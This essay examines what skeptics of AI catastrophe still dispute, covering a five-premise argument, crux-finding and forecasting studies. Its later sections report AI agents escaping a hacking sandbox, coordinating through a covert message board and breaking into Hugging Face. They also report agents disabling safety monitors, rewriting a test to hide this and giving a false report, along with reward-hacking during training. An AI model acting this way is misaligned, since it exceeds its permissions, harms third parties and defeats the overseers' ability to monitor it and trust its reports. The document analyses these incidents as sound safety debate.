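# What skeptics of AI physical catastrophe still contest now that models have internet and computer access

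## What skeptics now accept and what they still dispute

Skeptics of AI physical catastrophe accept that current AI models can act through computers, but think it very unlikely that a misaligned model could go on to kill or disable people on a vast scale. They include computer scientists, psychologists, security engineers and newspaper columnists, who agree on this conclusion much more than on the reasons for it. Their opponents, often called doomers, include senior staff at the largest AI companies. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that many people on both sides state a personal probability that AI will destroy humanity, known in the field as p(doom).

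An older, simpler objection was that software cannot act in the world. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. If the text is dangerous advice, a person still has to read it, believe it and act on it, and a person can switch the machine off. Jerry Kaplan, who took one of the first PhDs in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, still holds this view of chatbots. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) reports that he compares them to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and that he regards agents as another matter. Agents differ because developers have connected the model to tools. A browser lets it fetch pages and submit forms, code execution lets it run programs it has written, and computer use gives it a desktop with a screen, pointer and keyboard. Another program carries out the model's suggestions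 at once, so no person has to. The old objection still applies to jobs that need hands, materials, equipment or elapsed time, which computation alone cannot supply.

An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) describes an ordinary program that sends the model its goal and current state, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, records the result and repeats the process. The model doesn't need to be conscious or want anything for this to work. A misaligned AI pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. The term covers a model that cheats on a test as well as one that plots against people. Physical catastrophe means death or lasting incapacity on a vast scale. Extinction, the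 death of every human being, is the extreme case. It needs a separate name because much of the dispute comes from people arguing about one while their opponents mean the other.

### The dispute of September 2026

Concern had been growing since July 2026, when the public learned that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence roughly means AI that easily outthinks people across a wide range of mental work. The post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Coxon told CNN that the danger could rise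 steeply as soon as 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can do AI research themselves and each generation builds a stronger successor. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* quotes him naming a new disease and attacks on infrastructure as the classic examples of how such a system would kill everyone, and criticizes the argument as vague.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue intended ends) at Anthropic, backed him within hours. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that concern generally rises with seniority. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026)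 reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Stuart Russell of Berkeley, another prominent figure who is worried, told AFP that such fears do not concern current systems and that he thinks human misuse is the higher risk over the next year or two (Prothom Alo, *Doomsday tech*).

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump rejected it, fearing for the American lead over China. In a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated September 9, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen (2026) cites this figure in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* but warns that critics have accused the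 firm of asking leading questions about AI.

Many of the replies criticized the speakers. Philip Ball, a science writer, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else, and remarked on how junior Coxon was. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and GZERO Media both questioned the industry's motives. GZERO Media pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were about to sell shares to the public and gained from making their products look all-powerful. Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), raised the possibility of "doom-bragging" after reporters obtained a draft Anthropic prospectus that warned of existential risks. Other skeptics disagreed with this line of criticism. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed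 out that Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies and was well placed to report what people there believe. Marcus thinks at least some of them do believe the warnings, but he gives them no special authority on whether the warnings are true, because expertise in building models is not expertise in war or in how the world works. The companies' motives don't seem to settle that question either, since a company can profit from a correct warning.

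Critics also objected to the probabilities. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that they were "absolutely unscientific". Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whom Hiltzik quotes, says such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The complaint is fair, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan told Mounk that extinction by AI was about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and he has no better method for that estimate than Hubinger has for 10%.

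The longest exchange began on September 20, when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined the debate and stood by his view that most of the doomers' scenarios are preposterous. Alexander answered at length in October. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, cites Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three.

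### How far the concession goes

Most of these skeptics grant that agents can have real effects through computers. Newport, a computer scientist, writes of "autonomous hacking attacks over the summer" and warns that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". Kaplan told Mounk that it would be wrong to say these systems "can't do a lot of damage". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to a lurid retelling of the Hugging Face affair but still wrote that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" (in Marcus, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). *Depth, Not Kind*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, includes the statement "All of it was real", though it opposes the whole vocabulary of conspiring machines.

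Pinker's position has moved furthest. Alexander quotes him in 2023 as saying of the chatbots of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By September 2026 he had admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, and he listed unconstrained agents, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, among the risks he takes seriously. Both points appear in a summary of his letter on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

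These statements were made after the break-ins. In 2025, the better-known skeptical writing was already about later stages of a possible catastrophe. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone attempting to cause extinction would face significant constraints. Marcus, reviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, took its details seriously and judged the argument flawed. Neither position depended on software being helpless, which may be why the summer's events did not change the skeptics' conclusions much.

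Some skeptics still deny that AI acts on its own. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, writes that AI "cannot think for itself, nor can it take independent actions". Hiltzik comes close to this view, writing that "Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own". Yet Higgins also reports that OpenAI's agents got into Australian and American government databases after failing at their assigned tasks, in ways the company had not predicted. He objects to calling the agents "rogue" because he thinks the word excuses the company. This leaves him little to dispute under the definition of an agent above, which depends only on whether a person approved each step.

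Newport accepts that some agents are dangerous, but only those that have hacking tools, an LLM stripped of its guardrails, few or no checks on what they execute, and days to run unsupervised. He says nobody is worried about ordinary coding agents, and he cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of their interactions that found no high-severity incident. Weeks later, *The 'War Games' Problem* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) relayed an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Both figures could be right, since an incident need not be severe, but the second makes it harder to attribute the trouble to one unusual kind of experiment.

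### The worried side's case, and where skeptics break it

The case for physical catastrophe needs five things to be true of some AI system:

1. It has a harmful aim.
2. It carries out a long plan in pursuit of that aim.
3. It gets physical work done, through machines or through people.
4. The harm reaches catastrophic scale.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Skeptics deny the first premise most often. Kaplan objects whenever anyone credits these programs with independent goals, and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that agents act of their own volition. But the premise does not require volition. As Singal notes, doomers have long argued that malice is unnecessary. Their stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI so intent on making paperclips that it sacrifices humanity to that goal. Pinker singles out this example as preposterous. *The 'War Games' Problem* insists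 that agents don't go rogue, then explains that software without specified limits will pursue every available option to reach its goal, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. Doomers could agree with that explanation. Breakthrough Journal also accepts that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage.

Franzen, a technology journalist, denies the danger for a different reason, arguing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. This is difficult to reconcile with the complaint of another skeptic, Pinker, that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it is hard to see why it should bring goodwill.

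Franzen, Hiltzik and GZERO Media say they fear people using AI for harm more than AI itself. A hostile user meets the first premise, so anyone who fears that such a user could kill many people with AI accepts the other premises to some degree. How much they accept is less clear, because the user also provides physical labor, money and a place to work.

On the second premise, Newport doubts that LLM-powered agents can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are more "jagged and limited" than company announcements suggest. Marx is also skeptical about superintelligence. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that early models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one more, while an internal OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually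 but says nobody has a compelling argument for where. This progress is evidence against the view that models will stay as they are. It is weaker evidence about long plans in messy surroundings, which a mathematics problem does not test.

The third premise is where the old objection survives. Pinker's version, which Alexander quotes before answering it, is that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge "attainable only by observation and experimentation". Talking Points Memo doubts that the connection points between data centers and the real world exist in the form that extinction stories require. A more formal treatment comes from Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, who starts from a standard formula:

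Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the damaging event, exposure is the value of what could be lost, and vulnerability is how much the event would damage it. Benthall observes that in most extinction stories the direct hazard is a weapon, and AI only makes the weapon cheaper or more likely. AI researchers then have no particular standing to say whether such a weapon is feasible, which is a question for other sciences. He concludes that people who take the risk seriously should treat public health institutions and disarmament as equally urgent. His argument applies less to Hinton's worry that AI could come to dominate humanity for its own survival, which does not depend on any one weapon. Benthall answers that this too is a question for people who study how domination has worked in the past, and that it requires examining who would pay the AI's running costs.

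Marcus is the clearest example of someone who denies the fourth premise. He says that even if machines had the motive and the superintelligence, and nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to show how this leads to the complete annihilation of the species. He has never seen anyone do so "with nuance and sophistication". But his argument concerns extinction. He said in October that AI will lead to loss of life (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). GZERO Media likewise expects crises, even deaths, but "not the end of civilization". A physical catastrophe could kill many people without ending civilization, and an argument against extinction does not settle how likely that is.

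Franzen expects that people trying to stop an AI catastrophe in time would fight back with many tools, including comparably powerful AIs that remain on the human side. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the recent incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, also sees the danger as mundane, and thinks the AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. Hiltzik says that humans can control these systems if they bother to, but that is a big condition, since Hugging Face raised the alarm in July rather than OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* finds a separate reason for calm in how slowly organizations adopt new technology.

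| Position | Who holds it | Premise denied | What they still grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have no aims of their own | Kaplan, interviewed by Mounk; Breakthrough Journal; Notes from the Circus; Higgins | 1 | The break-ins happened; Kaplan and Breakthrough Journal expect that such tools can do great damage |
| A very capable AI would value humanity | Franzen | 1, with 5 as a fallback | People may use AI to kill other people |
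| Language models are too limited | Newport; Marx | 2 | Newport: great harm without superintelligence |
| The physical world stands in the way | Pinker; Talking Points Memo; Benthall; Vermeer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times | 3 (Pinker also 1) | Pinker: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents are serious risks |
| The harm would stop short of extinction | Marcus; GZERO Media | 4, for extinction only | Loss of life |
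| People can keep control | Hiltzik in the Los Angeles Times; The Korea Times; Abbass, quoted by Prothom Alo | 5 | Companies or governments must do more than they do now |
| The industry has no right to frame the question | Ball | None in particular | |

Because the case needs all five premises, a skeptic can reach a low probability without being sure that any one of them is false. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 3%. Reaching Hubinger's 10% with five equally likely premises would require about 63% for each. An AI that has already carried out a long plan and found a way to get physical work done is presumably better than most at avoiding whoever would stop it, so the later premises become likelier once the earlier ones hold. Multiplying five estimates that ignore this would understate the risk.

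## How to tell whether a disagreement is a crux

A claim is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would substantially change your view of the conclusion. Suppose a skeptic says AI won't cause a physical catastrophe because agents are too unreliable to carry out a long plan. If convincing evidence that agents are reliable would make the skeptic worry about a catastrophe, reliability is a crux. If the skeptic would remain just as unworried for another reason, such as the difficulty of physical work, reliability isn't a crux for them, even if they bring it up often.

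A double crux is a crux for both sides. Whether agents will be reliable would be one if the skeptic would start worrying on learning that they will be, and a worried opponent would relax on learning that they won't. The term comes from CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) advises people who disagree to look for such a claim and discuss that. One reader commented there that the crux itself might contribute little, and that the method may work mainly because it gives people something to do besides trying to win. That could be true of conversations, but someone reading the arguments from outside still needs to know which evidence would matter.

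Many heated disagreements about AI are not cruxes. Higgins objects to calling agents "rogue", but a reader could accept or reject the word without changing their estimate of the danger. Other disagreements are only about timing. One person may expect AI to surpass human experts in 2028 and another in 2040, yet they may agree about everything that follows. The date becomes a crux if the extra years would change the outcome, for instance by giving people time to build defenses. A claim can also lose importance if there is another way to reach the same result. Whether robots will soon be dexterous matters much less if an AI could hire people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it.

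Some skeptics have no single crux. If a skeptic gives each of the five premises in the case for worry a 50% chance, becoming certain of one only raises the probability that all five are true from about 3% to about 6%.

### A worked example

Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, gives some claim C a 10% chance of being true, and would move to 0.5% if it were. These numbers fix one more, because the present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

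0.1% = (10% × 0.5%) + (90% × x), so x ≈ 0.056%

The skeptic would therefore drop to about 0.056% on learning that C is false. A worried person whose estimate is 20% whether or not C is true starts 200-fold above the skeptic. Learning that C is true narrows this to 40-fold, but the skeptic still puts catastrophe at one chance in 200, which most people would call very unlikely, and the gap in percentage points only falls from 19.9 to 19.5. The skeptic thinks C is probably false, in which case the two end up 360-fold apart. C is therefore a weak crux for the skeptic and not a crux for the worried person.

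*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much stronger hypothetical crux. Alice puts extinction by AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. Their whole disagreement is about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%, so they will agree almost completely once 2030 arrives.

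### The Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find cruxes of this kind. Their organization, the Forecasting Research Institute, had run a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that its specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The difference was largest for AI, and four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

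The follow-up, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. It had 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of them. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the medians do not show how common either view is.

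The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, forum debate and video calls, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the political attention AI was getting after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. This kind of persistent disagreement isn't unique to AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations,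 about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers tested 33 questions with quick ten-minute forecasts and four with forecasts of about an hour, and nearly all had a deadline around 2030. They covered such things as AI-caused disasters, war between major powers, regulation, robotics, interference in elections and the solution of famous mathematics problems. Each participant said how likely a yes was and what they would then think about existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues scored the answers by their value of information:

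Value of information = P(C) × D(if C) + P(not C) × D(if not C)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new estimates, measures how much more accurate a forecaster expects to become by switching from the old one to the new one. The researchers compared each score with that of an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For each person's best question, the median score was 5.3% of the oracle's among the worried and 9.5% among the skeptics. The invented claim C above would score about 6%, so even a crux that weak would have been comparable to the best questions most participants found.

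The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. For a typical pair, who started 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would close the gap by about 1.2 points on average, or roughly 5%. Most of that comes from the case where the answer is no and the worried person lowers their estimate of the risk. If the answer is yes, the median skeptic's estimate rises tenfold to 1%, but the typical pair ends up about 30 points apart because the worried person's estimate rises as well.

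Six questions had no informational value for the median person on either side. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Each group's most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The participants probably treated such changes as a sign of new evidence, but they trusted only their own side to judge it.

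### What the long-term disagreement was about

The two groups mostly agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

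The size of the gap depends heavily on which harm is in question and by when:

| What AI causes | Worried median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 5 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | about 1.3 |

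The six outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called the last row striking because it shows that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually. But very low well-being is not the same as mass death. The second row comes closest to physical catastrophe, and the groups' estimates there still differ by a factor of 32, so the dispute can't just be about whether a few people would survive.

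Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to different expectations about four things: how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These differences rested on a disagreement about evidence. Skeptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants thought history was a poor guide to something so new and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

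A disagreement about probability may make little difference to what people should do. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### What events have answered since 2023

One of the quick questions asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem. The answer is yes, because OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. The skeptics had thought this more likely than the worried group did, at 20% against 10%. Spectacular as the advance is, the question was a very poor crux, because neither side expected the answer to change their estimate of the risk much. The median skeptic's estimate was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no, and the median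 worried participant's was 20% if yes and about 24% if no.

The summer's break-ins bear on another question, which asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking under the question's rules, so OpenAI's agents met that condition, but the question also requires the developer to act against the system itself. Even if both conditions had been met, the median skeptic's estimate would have moved only to 0.2%. The break-in at Hugging Face does not by itself resolve the METR question, which requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

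The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. This counts against relying on superforecasters' sense of how slowly AI will develop, but it doesn't establish that the specialists are right about extinction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025.

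The 2023 forecasts record how people expected to react, which is weaker evidence than how they do react. Worried participants often predicted that particular policies would barely affect their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of policy attention. Pinker, a public skeptic, now has a higher opinion of language models but has not changed his view of most doom scenarios. This roughly fits the study, whose skeptics expected the answers to most questions about AI's abilities to change their estimates very little.

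### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody has a sound basis for a probability of extinction by AI. There are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so any such number is only somebody's judgment. Vermeer similarly complains that such forecasts resemble prophecies.

The Institute's study gives them some support. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods, and most research on forecasting skill covers two years or less. Participants also answered one question twice, about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size. The median worried participant's estimate after such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the version that took about an hour. The second figure was lower than the group's ordinary estimate, which means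 the disasters had become mildly reassuring rather than alarming.

Finding a crux does not seem to require exact numbers. A skeptic who says "if agents became reliable I would still not worry, because they have no hands" has shown that reliability is not the crux, without giving a probability. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, takes this approach by sorting the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones to find where they disagree. The approach can't measure how strong a crux is, and it relies on people knowing what would change their minds. Comparing what they say with what they concluded after an actual surprise is a useful check.

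### Three questions for each dispute

Three questions help to sort the remaining disputes, and none of them needs a precise probability.

1. Would a reversal change the conclusion? Imagine that the skeptic loses the point completely, and then that the worried side does. If only one of them would change their mind, it is a crux for that side alone. The conclusion has to stay the same throughout, whether it is extinction or a lesser catastrophe.
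2. Can an AI bypass the obstacle? It might use people in place of machines, or many attempts in place of one reliable one. The skeptic's argument then has to cover the alternative route too.
3. Does the obstacle last as AI improves? Some obstacles come from the weaknesses of present models, while others come from materials, elapsed time or other people's resistance. A temporary obstacle can still matter a great deal, but only if somebody uses the delay to make the world safer.

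## Whether the agents acted on their own

Many skeptics blame the summer's break-ins on careless people, not dangerous machines. If they are right, the break-ins are poor evidence for the first premise of the worried side's case, that some AI system will have a harmful aim. The Hugging Face incident is the best one to check because there are two detailed accounts of it. OpenAI published a technical report on the whole incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined the week of July 7 to 13 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

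### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was a research model, not meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This second model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

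Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. The agents shared one internal service, which supplied software packages, and they discovered that they could leave each other notes on it. In July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used this unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

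| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training left notes for each other, and some reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw both |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights over the package service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent traffic crashed the service | OpenAI found the intrusion, fixed the flaw, replaced the service and resumed testing |
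| July 8–10 | Agents built a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
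| July 19–21 | Agents running another research model took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the test, connect it to Hugging Face on July 20 and tell the public on July 21 |

OpenAI therefore did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had contacted law enforcement.

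The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face because of a mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the imaginary check, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about it.

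Wijk and colleagues examined the working notes that 100 agents, all of which joined during the busiest hour, wrote before acting. In 97 cases the notes showed interest in the scorer, in 89 an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and in 21 a wish to help other agents. An AI model classified the notes, and the investigators had little time to check the results.

The agents often acknowledged in their notes that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another made the same point and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One stayed out because the attack was malicious, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

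### The case that people were to blame

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Hiltzik, who quotes Mitchell in the Los Angeles Times, adds that the hack happened because OpenAI had disabled guardrails that would have prevented it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering could have prevented the incident, and that talk of machines with intentions lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful.

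The timeline supports much of this. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, and the company resumed testing the day after it replaced the compromised service. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the implications go well beyond one company, but he still calls the incident "a major security failure" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026).

Newport goes further in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, arguing that ExploitGym systems are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers. This is hard to reconcile with what the agents were told, which was that they could use only the intended flaw in the target software and that any other approach would fail. They had permission to hack the target, and their notes show that they could distinguish it from Hugging Face.

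Breakthrough Journal offers the fullest skeptical account. It says the agents learned these tactics in training, which rewarded undetected cheating and so made it more likely. It adds that impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox then made matters worse. OpenAI's report supports this account. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was rewarded too. Such probing became more common as training went on.

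People worried about AI accept the same explanation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, suggested in September that graders had rewarded successful cheating, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Developers use rewards to produce much of an agent's behavior, good and bad, so bad behavior learned this way is still real. The explanation would be reassuring if developers could easily stop rewarding cheating. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

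### Whether released products behave better

Breakthrough Journal also argues that every high-profile incident has involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits. It compares these tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. It says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models under reasonable safeguards.

OpenAI has some evidence in favor of this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it gave models on ExploitGym the instructions and supporting software that it uses in its products. The models then broke into systems outside the task less often, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. But the number of break-ins also depends on how many agents are running. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs on similar tasks would still produce 100 break-ins.

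OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by mid-October. The company warned that its first six reports were not a complete list and did not show how common such behavior is, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Many of the cases involved models that were unreleased or still in training, according to Breakthrough Journal, but several of the tasks were ordinary. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that correctly answered a question about large lakes, then, without asking, uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. Another model, asked for earnings figures in a California county, used an access key left exposed online. When that failed, it made the figures up.

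Two cases from October come closest to contradicting the claim about released models. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that both happened during OpenAI's everyday coding work and that OpenAI detected each on the day it happened. On October 3, a researcher told an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol not to send messages, to prevent a leak of employee feedback. The agent also applied this to the safety monitor's warnings and had them turned off. On October 6, an agent running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, was moving code. Another agent had warned it not to turn monitoring off, even temporarily. A helper agent removed the monitoring anyway and rewrote a test so that it confirmed the monitoring was gone. Astra left this out of its final report and, when asked, gave an answer that OpenAI calls false.

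OpenAI does not conclude that either agent was deliberately evading oversight. It thinks they may have put the assigned work first without understanding what the monitoring was for, but it has no satisfactory explanation. The company requires an automatic reviewer for this kind of internal coding work, but the reviewer apparently didn't stop these two agents. OpenAI has since strengthened it to detect and stop attempts to disable monitoring. In August, OpenAI had said that the same type of reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested.

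Evidence from ordinary customers is weaker. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents of deceptive or disobedient behavior in more than 180,000 conversations posted on X. People are more likely to post a conversation when something odd happens, so the count doesn't measure how often released models misbehave. But it suggests that the behavior also happens outside laboratories.

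None of these cases was a break-in as large as Hugging Face's by a commercial product with its safeguards on, so Breakthrough Journal's claim holds on that narrow point. But they contradict the broader suggestion that agents overstep only when someone is deliberately testing their limits.

### Blame, wishes and behavior

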